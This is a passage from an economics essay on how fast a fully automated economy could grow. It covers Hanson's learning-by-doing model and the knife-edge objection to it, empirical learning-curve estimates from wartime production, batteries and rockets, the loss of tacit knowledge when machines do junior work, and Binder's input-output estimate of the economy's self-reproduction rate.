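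| 4% (share falls to 0.24) | 5.1% | Infinite after 420 years |
| 10% | 6.4% | Infinite after 60 years |
| 25% | 9.9% | Infinite after 19 years |
| 50% | 18% | Infinite after 8 years |
| All | 45% | Infinite after 2.5 years |

After full automation, the first doubling of output takes 14 months, the second 7 and the third 4. These times are too short, especially in the lower rows of the table, because the calculation holds the interest rate constant, and the rate could not stay constant with growth this fast. Scarcer capital would delay the acceleration but not prevent it, because the condition for steady growth does not depend on saving.

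Trammell and Korinek built a smoother model on Hanson's idea, in which machines do a fraction of all tasks and experience makes capital more productive, with no separate learning curve for computers. If 1% more output eventually brings a third of a percent more technology, and the workforce grows at 1% a year, output grows at 1.2% when machines do a third of the tasks and at 4.5% when they do 70%. Steady growth becomes impossible at 75%, where the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. Above 75%, output becomes infinite in finite time even with a constant workforce. The threshold is much further away than in Hanson's example because that example starts with feedback of 0.91 and has a ninefold multiplier on computing. The existence of a threshold therefore seems robust, but its position seems to depend on the model's assumptions.

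### What full automation requires

Under full automation, $\tilde\alpha$ is zero and computers have a share of 0.27. In Hanson's example, the exponents on capital, technology, labour and computers happen to sum to one ($\beta + \varphi + \alpha + \gamma = 0.5 + 0.23 + 0.25 + 0.02 = 1$). The feedback is therefore one even without learning in computer production, so any positive $\psi$ rules out steady growth. The high value of $\psi$, 0.89, makes the acceleration much faster but is not needed to produce it.

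This depends on $\varphi$. If it is 0.15 instead of 0.23, the exponents add up to 0.92 and learning about computers has to make up the difference. The condition for acceleration is

$$0.5 + 0.15 + \frac{0.27}{1-\psi} > 1$$

which requires $\psi$ to be above about 0.23.

Below that value, growth fades towards zero. People no longer contribute to production, so population growth no longer drives the economy, and no other outside source of growth has replaced it. Each doubling of output still improves technology, but not enough to make the next doubling as fast. The fade can be slow. With $\psi$ at 0.1, an economy growing at 3% when the fade begins would grow at 1.5% after 120 years and at 0.75% after 360.

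But an economy with such weak learning would not have grown at 4.3% in the past. Some of its progress must have had another source, and the forecast depends on whether that source continues. Suppose that learning accounts for the same fraction of past progress in general technology and in computers, and that the rest comes from an outside trend that continues as before. If the fraction is a tenth, growth after full automation is 56% a year, compared with 45% in the constant-rate model. If it is a quarter, growth is 103%. If it is more than about 38%, steady growth is impossible and the model predicts acceleration.

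### The same past, up to a point

The constant-rate and learning versions reproduce the same growth before automation but respond differently to changes in population growth. If population growth fell from 1.5% to 0.75%, output growth would fall only to 3.9% with constant rates of progress, but would eventually halve with learning. With a constant population, output growth would still be 3.5% in the constant-rate version but zero in the learning version.

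So history could, in principle, help to choose between them. Arrow's model also implies that output per person grows faster where population grows faster. Romer (1986), in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, called this implication empirically questionable and saw it as a weakness of the model. But Jones, in *Growth and Ideas*, warns against simple comparisons between countries, since they differ in other ways too. Ideas also cross borders, so the relevant population is that of all the countries that contribute to world research.

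Jones also raises a problem for Hanson's calibration of $\varphi$ and $\psi$, which assumes that the economy was already on its permanent growth path. US growth has been stable for a long time, but Jones attributes about 80% of it since the Second World War to rising education and research intensity, neither of which can rise forever, and only about 20% to population growth in the countries that produce ideas. A long run of temporary boosts can thus produce steady growth. If the economy was not on its permanent path, dividing one growth rate by another may give the wrong exponents.

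### Arrow's condition and Romer's

Before automation, Hanson's learning economy behaves like Arrow's, where output per person keeps growing only if the workforce grows. Experience gives Arrow's economy increasing returns to capital and labour together, but with a fixed workforce each extra unit of capital still adds less output than the last. This means its feedback value is below one, so growth cannot sustain itself without an outside source such as a growing workforce.

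Romer removed the need for a growing workforce by treating knowledge as a kind of capital, with each addition raising output by more than the last. This alone would let growth accelerate without limit. But research has diminishing returns in Romer's model, so doubling the resources that go into it does not double the new knowledge, and knowledge cannot grow faster than some maximum rate. Growth in output per person can keep rising, but never above a ceiling. Romer supported this with data from the most productive country of each period. Output per hour was roughly flat in the eighteenth-century Netherlands, and grew at 1.4% a year in Britain from 1820 to 1890 and at 2.3% in the United States from 1890 to 1979.

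*Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing* explains that in the simpler version, with a learning exponent of exactly one, the long-run growth rate depends on how much people save. In Arrow's case, saving has no effect on the long-run rate.

Full automation takes Hanson's model out of Arrow's case, because it removes the outside push. What happens next depends on whether the feedback is below, equal to or above one. A ceiling like Romer's would change the last of these outcomes. Suppose general technology could never improve by more than 5% a year, and computer prices could never halve more than once a year. Growth would then accelerate until it reached those limits, and from there the constant-rate formula would apply again:

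$$g_Y = \frac{0.05 + 0.27 \times 0.693}{0.23} = 103\%$$

Output would double every eight months, which is extremely fast but steady. The ceilings in this example are invented, and Hanson's model does not specify where real ceilings would lie.

### The objection from finely balanced exponents

Economists have long objected that models in which growth sustains itself without a growing population need exactly constant returns to everything that people can accumulate. Jones traces this objection back to the 1960s. With slightly diminishing returns, growth dies out, as others had noted before Solow. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), Solow worked out what happens with slightly increasing returns. In his example, output is $K^{1.05}$, so 20% more capital gives a bit more than 21% more output, which might be impossible to distinguish from constant returns in data. If people save a tenth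 of output and the capital stock starts out worth one year's output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years.

Putting the date of infinite output a million years away does not answer the objection, because the exponent would then have to be about 1.00001, which nobody could tell apart from one. Solow wrote that "you would have to believe in the tooth fairy" to expect exactly constant returns.

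Before automation, growth in Hanson's model can be steady with any feedback below one, although the growth rate becomes very sensitive to the exponents as the feedback approaches one. After full automation, without an outside source of progress, growth can be steady only if the feedback is exactly one, and there is no reason to expect the product shares and learning exponents of an automated economy to produce exactly that value.

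Jones replies that every model of steady growth assumes somewhere that some quantity grows in exact proportion to its own level. Solow's 1956 model assumes, without explanation, that technology improves at a constant percentage rate, and the constant-rate version of Hanson's model shares this assumption. Jones proposes population growth as the easiest place to defend such an assumption, because twice as many people have about twice as many children, whereas there is little reason to think that twice as much knowledge leads to exactly twice as many discoveries.

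This is a good defence of steady growth in an economy that runs on human labour, but it is much less useful for an automated one, where human population growth has almost no effect on output. The number of machines can also grow, but building them takes capital, land and technology, so doubling the machines at work does not by itself double the production of new ones.

Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, argue that the fine balance comes from the power functions that economists use for convenience. The returns to knowledge may be increasing at some levels and decreasing at others, as long as the growth rate of knowledge settles at a positive constant. In their example, a CES function combines existing knowledge with research labour. Knowledge can grow forever with a constant population if the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, but not if it is below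 one. The usual power function is the borderline case, with an elasticity of exactly one, and nobody knows whether the real elasticity is above or below that.

That replaces a single permissible value with a whole range. But the function in their example also has constant returns to knowledge and labour together, which is itself an exact condition. Groth (2010), in *A review of innovation-based growth models*, argues more generally that returns which only approach a constant are still a special case, because a tiny deviation leads to a completely different long run. Groth accepts Jones's observation that all steady growth needs such an assumption, but adds that some of these assumptions are easier to defend than others. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, notes that firm and industry data have not yet confirmed the exact spillover strength these models typically need.

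Another response is to put less weight on the infinitely long run. *The Long-Run Implications of Growth Theories* (Temple, 2003) argues that economists' emphasis on it is often misguided and draws too much attention to knife-edge assumptions. Hanson's example supports this, since labour shares of 0.241 and 0.24 lie on opposite sides of the threshold, yet a century later growth differs by only about one percentage point. Over the next few decades, how far the feedback is above or below one matters far more than whether it is just above or just below.

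The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* extends the dispute to AI forecasts, tracing the projections of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu to endogenous growth theory, particularly the AK model, where capital has an exponent of exactly one. This seems a weak objection to fast growth after automation. The exponent should be near one in an economy where machines do the work, because people can then produce nearly every input except land. If land has a share of 5%, the exponent is 0.95 before any learning, and fairly modest learning is enough to push the feedback above one. Growth stays constant only if the feedback is exactly one. Someone who rejects such an exact balance should therefore expect growth in an automated economy without outside progress either to slow down or to accelerate, and this argument alone gives no reason to think a slowdown is more likely.

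### Why Hanson kept constant rates

Hanson presents the learning version as a demonstration and returns to constant rates for the rest of the paper, so that readers have no reason to suspect a rigged result. Even without learning by doing, growth rises tenfold under constant rates and diminishing returns. Hanson thinks these assumptions probably lead to an underestimate.

Using the constant-rate model is conservative if the progress that learning does not explain continues after automation, because adding learning can then only raise the forecast, as the mixed examples showed. But in that model, technology keeps improving whatever happens in the economy. If past progress depended on something that automation does not expand, such as a growing number of human researchers, and learning is weak, growth could fall well below 45% and eventually fade.

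## Evidence on learning by doing, and what automation changes about it

Hanson chose $\varphi$ and $\psi$ on the assumption that experience explains all past progress. The true share is hard to measure because experience in most industries grows at a fairly steady rate, so its effect is difficult to separate from that of other changes over time.

### Time or experience

According to Wright's law, the cost of a unit, $c$, is a power of the number of units made so far, $Z$:

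$$c = c_0\,Z^{-b}$$

Each doubling of $Z$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$, so the fall of a fifth that Wright found for airframes corresponds to an exponent of 0.32. The rival view is that costs fall at some rate $m$ as time passes, however much anyone produces. Researchers call this Moore's law, after the best-known case, computer chips, but they apply it to any product:

$$c = c_0\,e^{-mt}$$

Suppose cumulative production grows at a steady rate $g$, so that $Z$ is proportional to $e^{gt}$. Then

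$$e^{-mt} = \left(e^{gt}\right)^{-m/g} \propto Z^{-m/g}$$

An experience curve with exponent $m/g$ therefore fits the data exactly as well as the time trend does.

For example, if production of some good has always grown by 5% a year and its cost has fallen by 2% a year, the exponent is 0.4, which means that cost falls by 24% with each doubling of experience. If production then suddenly starts growing ten times faster, at 50% a year, the growth of experience rises only gradually, because the industry has already accumulated 20 years' worth of output at the current rate. Experience grows at 5% a year at first, 29% after five years and 47% after ten. The table gives the cost as a percentage of its level when production growth sped up. The middle column is for the case where time and experience each caused half of the past decline.

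| Years since production sped up | Time only | Half and half | Experience only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 82 | 74 |
| 10 | 82 | 52 | 33 |
| 20 | 67 | 18 | 5 |

After 20 years, two explanations that fitted the past equally well differ by a factor of about 15.

Falling costs can also cause production to grow, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a model by the economist William Nordhaus to explain this problem. Suppose that nobody learns anything from production, and costs fall by 3% a year because of discoveries made elsewhere. If the lower price raises sales by 3% a year, and demand grows by another 3% for other reasons, production grows by 6%. Plotting cost against cumulative production will then show costs falling by 29% with each doubling (an exponent of 0.5), even though none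 of the fall came from learning.

The same mistake could account for all of Hanson's $\psi$. In the constant-rate version of the model, people buy more computers because prices fall, and experience has no effect on prices. A statistician in that economy would still measure an experience exponent of 0.89, because Hanson calculated $\psi$ from that economy's growth rates.

Comparing forecasts has not settled the question. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production data on 62 technologies, from chemicals and beer to transistors, covering 10 to 39 years each. They fitted each law to the early part of a series and forecast the rest. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind, and the differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws. Production had grown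 roughly exponentially in nearly every case, and the measured exponents were close to $m/g$. A law combining time and experience fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison, as one would expect if the data cannot separate the two. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again gave Wright's law only a slight advantage. When one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar one in the same direction.

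Wright's law and the time trend will give different cost forecasts if production slows down. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, expect solar electricity to cost about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the time trend continues. But at their present growth rates, solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by around 2036, so installation has to slow before then. With that slowdown, Wright's law gives a cost of 12 to 15 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer regard the choice between the two laws as an open question. Automation would have the opposite effect, making the Wright's law forecast the lower of the two.

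### A wartime surge in production

The best evidence on learning by doing comes from US weapons production during the Second World War. The government ordered weapons according to what the armed forces needed, with little regard to price, so prices had little effect on demand. Production also rose enormously and then fell, which weakens the correlation between experience and time.

One of the products that Lafond and colleagues studied was a Ford armoured car. Production began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month in September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The hours of work per car kept falling throughout. That is hard to explain by economies of scale, which should have gone into reverse, but both experience and time could explain it. To separate them, Lafond and colleagues used three larger sets of data:

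| Data | Experience exponent | Fall per doubling | Share of decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per unit, 152 monthly series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 0.22 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products, early and late in the war | 0.055 | 4% | 60% |
| Indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department | 0.11 | 7% | 54% |

The study concludes that experience and time contributed about equally. The contract-price result is the least secure, because the effect of experience disappears when each branch has its own time trend. The results also depend on guesses about how much experience firms had before the war, although no plausible guess raised time's share above about 70%.

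The wartime data are especially relevant to an automated economy because production grew so fast. In the contract-price data, experience grew by 3.5% a month, or about 42% a year, close to the 45% annual output growth in Hanson's automated economy. So learning by doing can continue when experience grows that fast, at least for a few years and for products whose designs hardly change.

The progress attributed to time might not have happened without the war. In the data on hours of work, the time trend is 2.2% a month, or about 26% a year, far faster than ordinary technical progress. It probably includes the effects of new machinery, and perhaps military research, that the war effort paid for. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research, and they accept that this gap could in principle have inflated both estimates. They doubt that the effect was large, because military research often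 aimed at better weapons rather than cheaper ones. They also describe an earlier study of Liberty cargo ships by the economist Peter Thompson, who found that additional equipment had caused much of the improvement others had attributed to learning.

Faster growth after automation could also speed up any part of the time trend that was a response to higher spending, but more production would not speed up a part that came from slow scientific progress elsewhere. The wartime data are not enough to distinguish these cases, so an experience share of one half seems a reasonable estimate of what production itself contributes, but not of everything that responds to a growing economy.

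### Batteries and rockets

Recent studies also find that learning has a weaker effect once they control for other causes of falling costs. The cost of electric-car batteries has fallen by more than 90% in a decade. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each doubling of experience lowers battery costs by 9.2% (7.5% in the study's first version), after controlling for industry-wide technical progress, economies of scale, input costs and experience in assembling cars. At 9.2% per doubling, learning alone would need about 24 doublings, a 15-million-fold increase in experience, to cut costs by 90%. Most of the decline must therefore have had other causes, some of which may depend on the size of the industry.

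Launch costs have fallen much faster with experience across the rocket industry as a whole than within families of related rockets. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) assembled data on 4,405 launches since 1960. The average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from $87,000 to under $4,000, or by 21% for each doubling of the total payload launched. Within a family, it fell by only about 6% per doubling. Until 1995 the average cost within families rose, and the whole decline came from moving payload to cheaper rockets. Since then costs within families have also fallen, but the move to cheaper rockets has contributed more to the overall decline.

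The right figure to use in a growth model depends on what leads to better rockets. If a larger launch industry attracts more designers and competitors, new designs are, in a broad sense, a result of production, and the higher figure is more accurate. The lower figure is more accurate if the designs come from research that would have happened anyway.

### Learning that runs out, and learning that people forget

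Wright's law sets no limit on learning, but the economist Alwyn Young argued in the early 1990s that learning about any one product is limited. After enough practice there is little left to discover, and progress continues only if inventors supply new products to learn about. Invention also depends on learning in Young's model, because a new technology may be no better than the old one until producers have practiced using it.

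Measured gains from learning by doing vary widely, which fits the idea that there is much more to learn in some activities than in others. Jovanovic (1995) reports gains of a few percent in some tasks that people do alone, and up to tenfold gains in group activities such as assembling airframes. Firms pay for much of this improvement. When they introduce a new process, they train workers, assign extra engineers and fix faulty equipment, and the resulting gains look like learning by doing in the data.

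Wind power illustrates a slightly different limit. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but that the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in nearly three decades. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up a growing share of the total, and the cost of wind electricity approaches a floor of about 35 dollars per megawatt-hour.

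A faster economy would reach such limits sooner. If a product's makers have nothing more to learn after ten doublings of experience, they reach that point in about 160 years when production grows at 4.3% a year, but in 15 years when it grows at 45%. After that, progress depends on how quickly new products arrive. Bounded learning can therefore have the same effect as the ceilings on progress discussed earlier. The rate at which growth settles depends on whether automation also speeds up invention.

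People and organisations also forget. *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, finds that unit costs do not always fall as cumulative production rises, because experience loses value over time. Only part of that experience carries over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. For memory chips, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found carry-over between generations in only two of seven cases, according to Lafond and colleagues.

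Forgetting turns out to matter less in a fast-growing economy. If a fraction $\delta$ of experience $X$ disappears each year while output $Y$ adds to it, then

$$\dot X = Y - \delta X, \qquad \text{and on a steady path} \qquad X = \frac{Y}{g+\delta}$$

Forgetting does not change the long-run growth rate in Hanson's formula, because experience still grows at the same rate as output. It only lowers the level of technology. If people forget 10% of their experience a year, they retain 30% of everything ever accumulated when growth is 4.3%, but 82% when growth is 45%, because most of that experience is recent. Incomplete transfer of experience between product generations is a more serious problem for a fast-growing economy if it replaces its products more often.

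### Measured exponents in Hanson's model

The table compares Hanson's two exponents with the measured ones. Its last column shows whether each estimate allows for other causes of progress over time or attributes the whole decline to experience.

| Case | Fall per doubling | Exponent | Allows for time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers in Hanson's example ($\psi$) | 46% | 0.89 | No |
| Rockets, whole industry | 21% | 0.34 | No |
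| Wright's airframes | 20% | 0.32 | No |
| General technology in Hanson's example ($\varphi$) | 15% | 0.23 | No |
| Wartime hours of work | 14% | 0.22 | Yes |
| Batteries | 9% | 0.14 | Yes |
| Wartime contract prices | 7% | 0.11 | Yes |
| Rockets, same family | 6% | 0.09 | Yes |
| Wartime unit costs | 4% | 0.055 | Yes |

Hanson's $\psi$ is far higher than the other estimates. Computer makers may well learn more from experience than other producers, but decades of semiconductor research surely lowered prices too.

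The value of $\varphi$ looks more reasonable, though probably still too high. It is close to the wartime figure for hours of work, but hours per unit also fall when workers get more machinery, which Hanson counts separately as capital. The exponents for wartime unit costs and contract prices are fairer comparisons, and $\varphi$ is two to four times as large. But those exponents measure only what firms learn from making the same kind of product, while $\varphi$ should also include what industries learn from one another. Lafond and colleagues looked for learning across industries by adding total wartime production to their equations. They found no consistent effect, though four years may be too short for one to appear.

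These measurements weaken the case for runaway growth in Hanson's example but do not eliminate it. The next table assumes full automation and uses each wartime exponent for both $\varphi$ and $\psi$. As before, steady growth is impossible when the feedback is above one, and the case with a fixed share of 5% scales up Hanson's product shares.

| Exponent | Feedback, fixed share 23% (Hanson) | Feedback, fixed share 5% | Growth with a fixed share of 23% if other progress continues |
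|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 63% |
| 0.11 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 106% |
| 0.22 | 1.06 | 1.26 | Accelerates without limit |

The last column adds an outside trend, just strong enough to account for the past progress that learning doesn't explain. With this trend, even the weakest learning raises growth from 45% to 63%. Without it after automation, growth fades in the first two rows with Hanson's shares. With a fixed share of 5%, growth accelerates in every row.

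Whether growth accelerates therefore depends about as much on the share of land and other fixed inputs as on the strength of learning. The three measured learning exponents differ by a factor of four, but reducing the fixed share from 23% to 5% changes the outcome for two of them. These calculations ignore limits to learning, which would eventually stop any acceleration.

### Who learns when machines do the work

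All the measured exponents come from workplaces where people did at least part of the work and noticed what was going wrong. Replacing these people might therefore change the exponents.

The best evidence on where knowledge from learning by doing is held comes from *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013), which used detailed records of hundreds of processes at a major carmaker's assembly plant. Workers were an important channel for learning, but most of the knowledge did not stay with them. This fits with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity, which could turn a worker's discovery into a change in the process. The study also documents how workers on one shift passed on what they had learned to workers on another.

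If other factories are similar, a firm could replace its workers without losing most of what it has learned. To keep learning, it would still need something to spot problems, as the workers did. Machines with good sensors might do that better than people, or they might repeat the same error thousands of times without detecting it. The car plant offers no evidence on this, because people spotted the problems there.

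Trammell and Korinek raise the related possibility that even a very large number of automated researchers may need information that only economic activity generates, such as how products fail or what customers do with them. If this information complements research, each additional researcher adds less unless the economy also produces more information. For instance, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, a hundredfold increase in researchers less than doubles the effective research input if the amount of information stays fixed, just as a hundredfold increase in machines less than doubled output in the earlier example with a fixed workforce.

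Some support for this comes from AI itself. Trammell and Korinek note that the performance of AI models depends on both computing power and data, which are complements in training. Recent models improved quickly partly because developers learned to use the huge stock of text on the internet. Further large advances may require continually collecting what people learn on the job, which is much slower than copying web pages.

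In that case, the scarce input to research would grow with output rather than with the number of chips, and research would behave much like learning by doing. With the US estimate of about 0.32 for $\lambda/\beta$, technology would in the long run grow about 0.32% for every 1% growth in output, the same as with a learning exponent of 0.32. Automating research alone could therefore give only a limited boost. Automating production as well would relieve the shortage, because a larger economy generates more information.

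How much this matters probably varies by field. A machine can check a mathematical proof without any new information from the economy, but it cannot find out how a new material wears unless somebody uses it. Trammell and Korinek do not estimate the size of the effect, and the exponents from wartime factories cannot be used to estimate it because they describe production costs, not research.

### The experience that people would lose

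Automation could also slow progress by taking away the work people learn from. This is a concern if the economy still depends on human experts but machines do the junior work that used to train them.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models this with two generations, novices and experts. By doing routine tasks, novices pick up tacit knowledge, the practical judgement that experts cannot easily write down. Since novices have no savings and cannot borrow against their future skills, they pay for this training by working for low wages. When a machine can do the routine tasks, an expert gains from using it but does not bear the full loss to later generations, so firms automate too much. Output rises at first, but long-run growth falls.

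For an economy that grew at a rate $g$ before, the loss of yearly growth in output per person is

$$\Delta g = (1+g)\left[1-\left(1-a\,x^{1/\theta}\right)^{\theta/T}\right]$$

Here $a$ is the fraction of entry-level tasks that firms automate, and $x$ is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, which Ide sets at 65%. $\theta$, set at 0.5, measures how much experts differ in skill, and $T$ is the length of each career stage, 20 years. If growth is initially 2% a year, automating 5% of entry-level tasks lowers it by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35.

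These losses are small in any one year, but they compound. Ide combines the 30% case with another forecast, in which AI brings a one-time 7% increase in productivity. The losses erase this gain within 20 years, and by 2100 output is 14% lower than it would have been without AI. If new junior jobs replace the old ones after 20 years, growth recovers, but the lost knowledge still cancels the initial gain.

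Ide presents the numbers as an illustration, not a forecast, and leaves out any contribution of AI to innovation. The most doubtful input seems to be the 65%, which comes from research on how knowledge spreads between firms and countries; the share that passes from senior to junior colleagues may differ. AI systems that give people access to expert knowledge could also make up for part of the loss, although they might make novices less keen to learn.

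In a revised version of the model, growth can fall even if every novice still finds work, because the best experts use machines and take on fewer novices. More novices then work with less skilled experts and learn less. Growth can instead rise if machines allow the best experts to run more projects, since they may then train more novices than before. The early evidence that Ide cites is mixed. One study found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while another found little effect on earnings in Denmark.

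Automation may increase or reduce human learning, depending on where the economy starts. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models workers who learn from the tasks they do and later become managers, who create new tasks. The same technology can do the workers' tasks and help the managers. If people learn enough on the job, the economy can have two stable outcomes. In one, cheaper technology helps managers create more tasks, which gives junior workers more to learn from and eventually produces better managers. In the other, it mainly replaces junior workers, and learning declines towards zero. A general tax on the technology could backfire because it would discourage both uses. Afrouzi and colleagues instead recommend taxing the profits from automating tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones.

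In a randomised experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, participants who used AI acquired fewer of the skills they would need to advance. The result supports the basic assumption that people learn less when a machine does the task, but it does not show how much an economy would lose over a generation.

Even the larger of Ide's estimates, 0.35 percentage points, is tiny compared with the extra growth in Hanson's automated economy. But a loss of that size would be serious if automation stopped at machines that could do junior work but not replace senior staff. Growth would then still depend on human experts, and there would be fewer good ones each decade. If machines eventually take over the senior work too, the loss of human skill no longer holds back output.

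### What machines can share

Machines have a large advantage over people as learners because one machine's knowledge can be copied to all the others. A new human worker has to learn nearly from the beginning, which takes 20 years in Ide's model, but a new copy of an AI system can skip that period.

Copying skills from one machine to another may be necessary for very fast growth. In Hanson's automated economy, the number of machine workers grows by 80% a year, so the average one is about 15 months old. If each machine had to learn its job individually, as people do, most of the workforce would always be inexperienced, and output would be lower than the model implies.

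Pooling experience can also make each machine more productive. If a thousand machines shared all their experience, each would be about twice as productive as a machine learning entirely alone with the wartime exponent of 0.11, and about four and a half times as productive with the exponent of 0.22. But workers in wartime factories already shared a good deal, so the measured exponents include part of this benefit.

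In research, the gain from sharing could be larger. Trammell and Korinek point out that human researchers can exchange what they know only slowly, whereas a larger investment in AI can go into one large, well-connected system. An AI developer can also run many copies of its most capable model, while human research has had to recruit less able people as it has expanded. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that $\lambda/\beta$ would be about 0.6 without this decline in ability, instead of a third.

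Sharing what machines learn largely answers the worry about lost training, at least for work that machines can do completely. It helps less with the shortage of information from the real world, because copying a discovery does not produce a new one. A thousand machines doing the same job in the same conditions will mostly run into the same problems, and competing firms may not share what their machines learn. Some information also takes time to collect, however many machines are available. If engineers need 20 years to find out how a new kind of bridge ages, Hanson's automated economy will double about 13 times in that period.

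## How fast a fully automated economy could grow with today's production methods

In the AK model, an economy can grow without learning or technical progress. The earlier example of this model assumed that a machine yields a third of its own value each year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series of essays, instead calculates a figure from US industrial statistics. The calculation assumes that robots and AI systems replace every worker and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

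### The self-reproduction rate

The self-reproduction rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can expand its capital stock with a given set of production methods if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it, so economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate.

A simple example is an economy that makes only steel and machines. In a year, one machine can either make two tonnes of steel or turn two tonnes of steel into one new machine. A new machine therefore takes two machine-years, one for the steel and one for the assembly. With half the machines in each job, 100 machines produce 50 new ones a year. If 10% of machines wear out each year, the stock grows at 40% a year and doubles in 21 months.

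That rate requires the right mix of machines. If 80 of the 100 machines can only make steel, the economy can make enough steel for 80 new machines a year but assemble only 20. Low productivity in one sector also slows the whole economy, though less than proportionally. If each steelmaking machine produced half as much, a new machine would take three machine-years instead of two, and growth would fall from 40% to 23%.

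With many sectors, the same accounting becomes

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{D}\mathbf{x} + g\,\mathbf{K}\mathbf{x}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ lists the output of every sector. The tables $\mathbf{M}$, $\mathbf{D}$ and $\mathbf{K}$ give, for each unit of output, the materials and services a sector uses up, the capital it must replace, and the capital it must own. The self-reproduction rate is the value of $g$ at which the equation balances with positive output in every sector, and the solution gives the mix of sectors that can sustain that rate.

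When wages are zero, this growth rate is also the maximum rate of profit (Vienneau 2014, *Even If Workers Could Live On Air*). In the steel example, a machine earns its owner 40% of its price each year, after deducting wear. Interest rates would be similarly high, as they are in Hanson's automated economy.

### From two sectors to 398

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other. Binder uses the US tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set, which cover 398 sectors. Binder adds statistics on the amount of equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Roads, water systems and public power stations are also included, which raises total capital from 27 to 34 trillion dollars.

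If labour were free and factories kept their present hours, the economy could grow at a continuous rate of 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years. Many factories stand idle at night and at weekends, so longer hours would raise the rate. The rate would be 0.85 at emergency utilisation, meaning wartime hours with normal stops for maintenance, and 1.38 if every plant ran every hour of the week. Binder expects a robot economy to grow at a rate between these two.

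Growing this fast would require a different mix of industries. On the fastest path, construction makes up about 20% of output (5% today), machinery 17% (1% today), and primary metals 7% (less than 1% today). Consumer goods and most services nearly disappear.

Other rich countries give similar results. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with a coarser set of 45 sectors, but excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom because of data problems. Figures for the other 16 range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, which is also the US figure in this version.

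It is less clear how far such tables can be extrapolated. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a summary of the series, notes that Leontief used them in 1945 to project US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But that forecast covered only five years, in which the economy's structure changed fairly little, whereas here machinery's share of output rises sixteenfold. The tables record average methods at 2017 prices, and a much larger machinery industry might run short of good suppliers or, just as plausibly, benefit from mass production. The capital statistics also cover only about 70 groups of industries, so each sector is assigned its group's average.

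Using 45 sectors instead of 398 changes the US result by only 11%, which suggests that tables with more than 398 sectors would give a similar result. But a small, indispensable industry that is hard to expand could still be hidden inside a larger sector.

### The cost of machine labour

A fully automated economy would have to build robots and computers to replace its workers, so labour would not be free. Binder adds one sector for robots and one for computers. A robot body costs 30,000 dollars in the central case and works almost continuously, replacing about four full-time workers. If its work is worth 30 dollars an hour, it does 30,000 dollars' worth in six weeks.

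For computing, Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that about $10^{15}$ operations a second may be enough to match a human brain. At that rate, a server with eight AI chips could do the work of about 130 full-time employees. The server and its share of the data centre cost 425,000 dollars, roughly what those employees earn in 17 days.

These costs lower the growth rate from 0.61 to 0.56 at present hours and from 0.85 to 0.79 at emergency utilisation. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate at emergency utilisation falls to 0.46, and the economy doubles every 1.5 years.

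Binder concludes correctly that the cost of machine labour matters little within this range. However, Carlsmith's range for the computing needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude. At emergency utilisation, the central costs add about 0.07 years to the doubling time, and costs ten times higher add about 0.7 years. If this pattern continued, costs a hundred times higher would lengthen the doubling time to about eight years. Robots are unlikely to be that expensive, but computing could be at first. Its cost would probably then come down, since the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast.

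Chip output might also be unable to double every year, however much is spent, because the most advanced factories depend on a few specialised suppliers and take years to build. In an online reply under the name djbinder, Binder argued that chip production needs only a small part of the economy's capital, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. But Binder had not studied the question in detail and conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

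The reply is fairly convincing for an economy that has already reached its fastest-growing mix. Data centres make up only about 0.5% of output there, so the economy could keep many more chip factories under construction. The reply is weaker for the first few years, when nobody has built the extra factories yet and supply could lag behind demand, as it did in 2026.

### Mines, fuel and land

A growing economy has to use poorer ores and deeper wells. Binder represents this by raising the capital that extraction needs per unit of output. At emergency utilisation, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.70 if all extraction needs twice as much capital, to 0.50 if it needs five times as much, and to 0.17 with twenty times as much. Nearly all of the effect comes from oil and gas. Realistic increases for metals lower the rate by only about 0.02.

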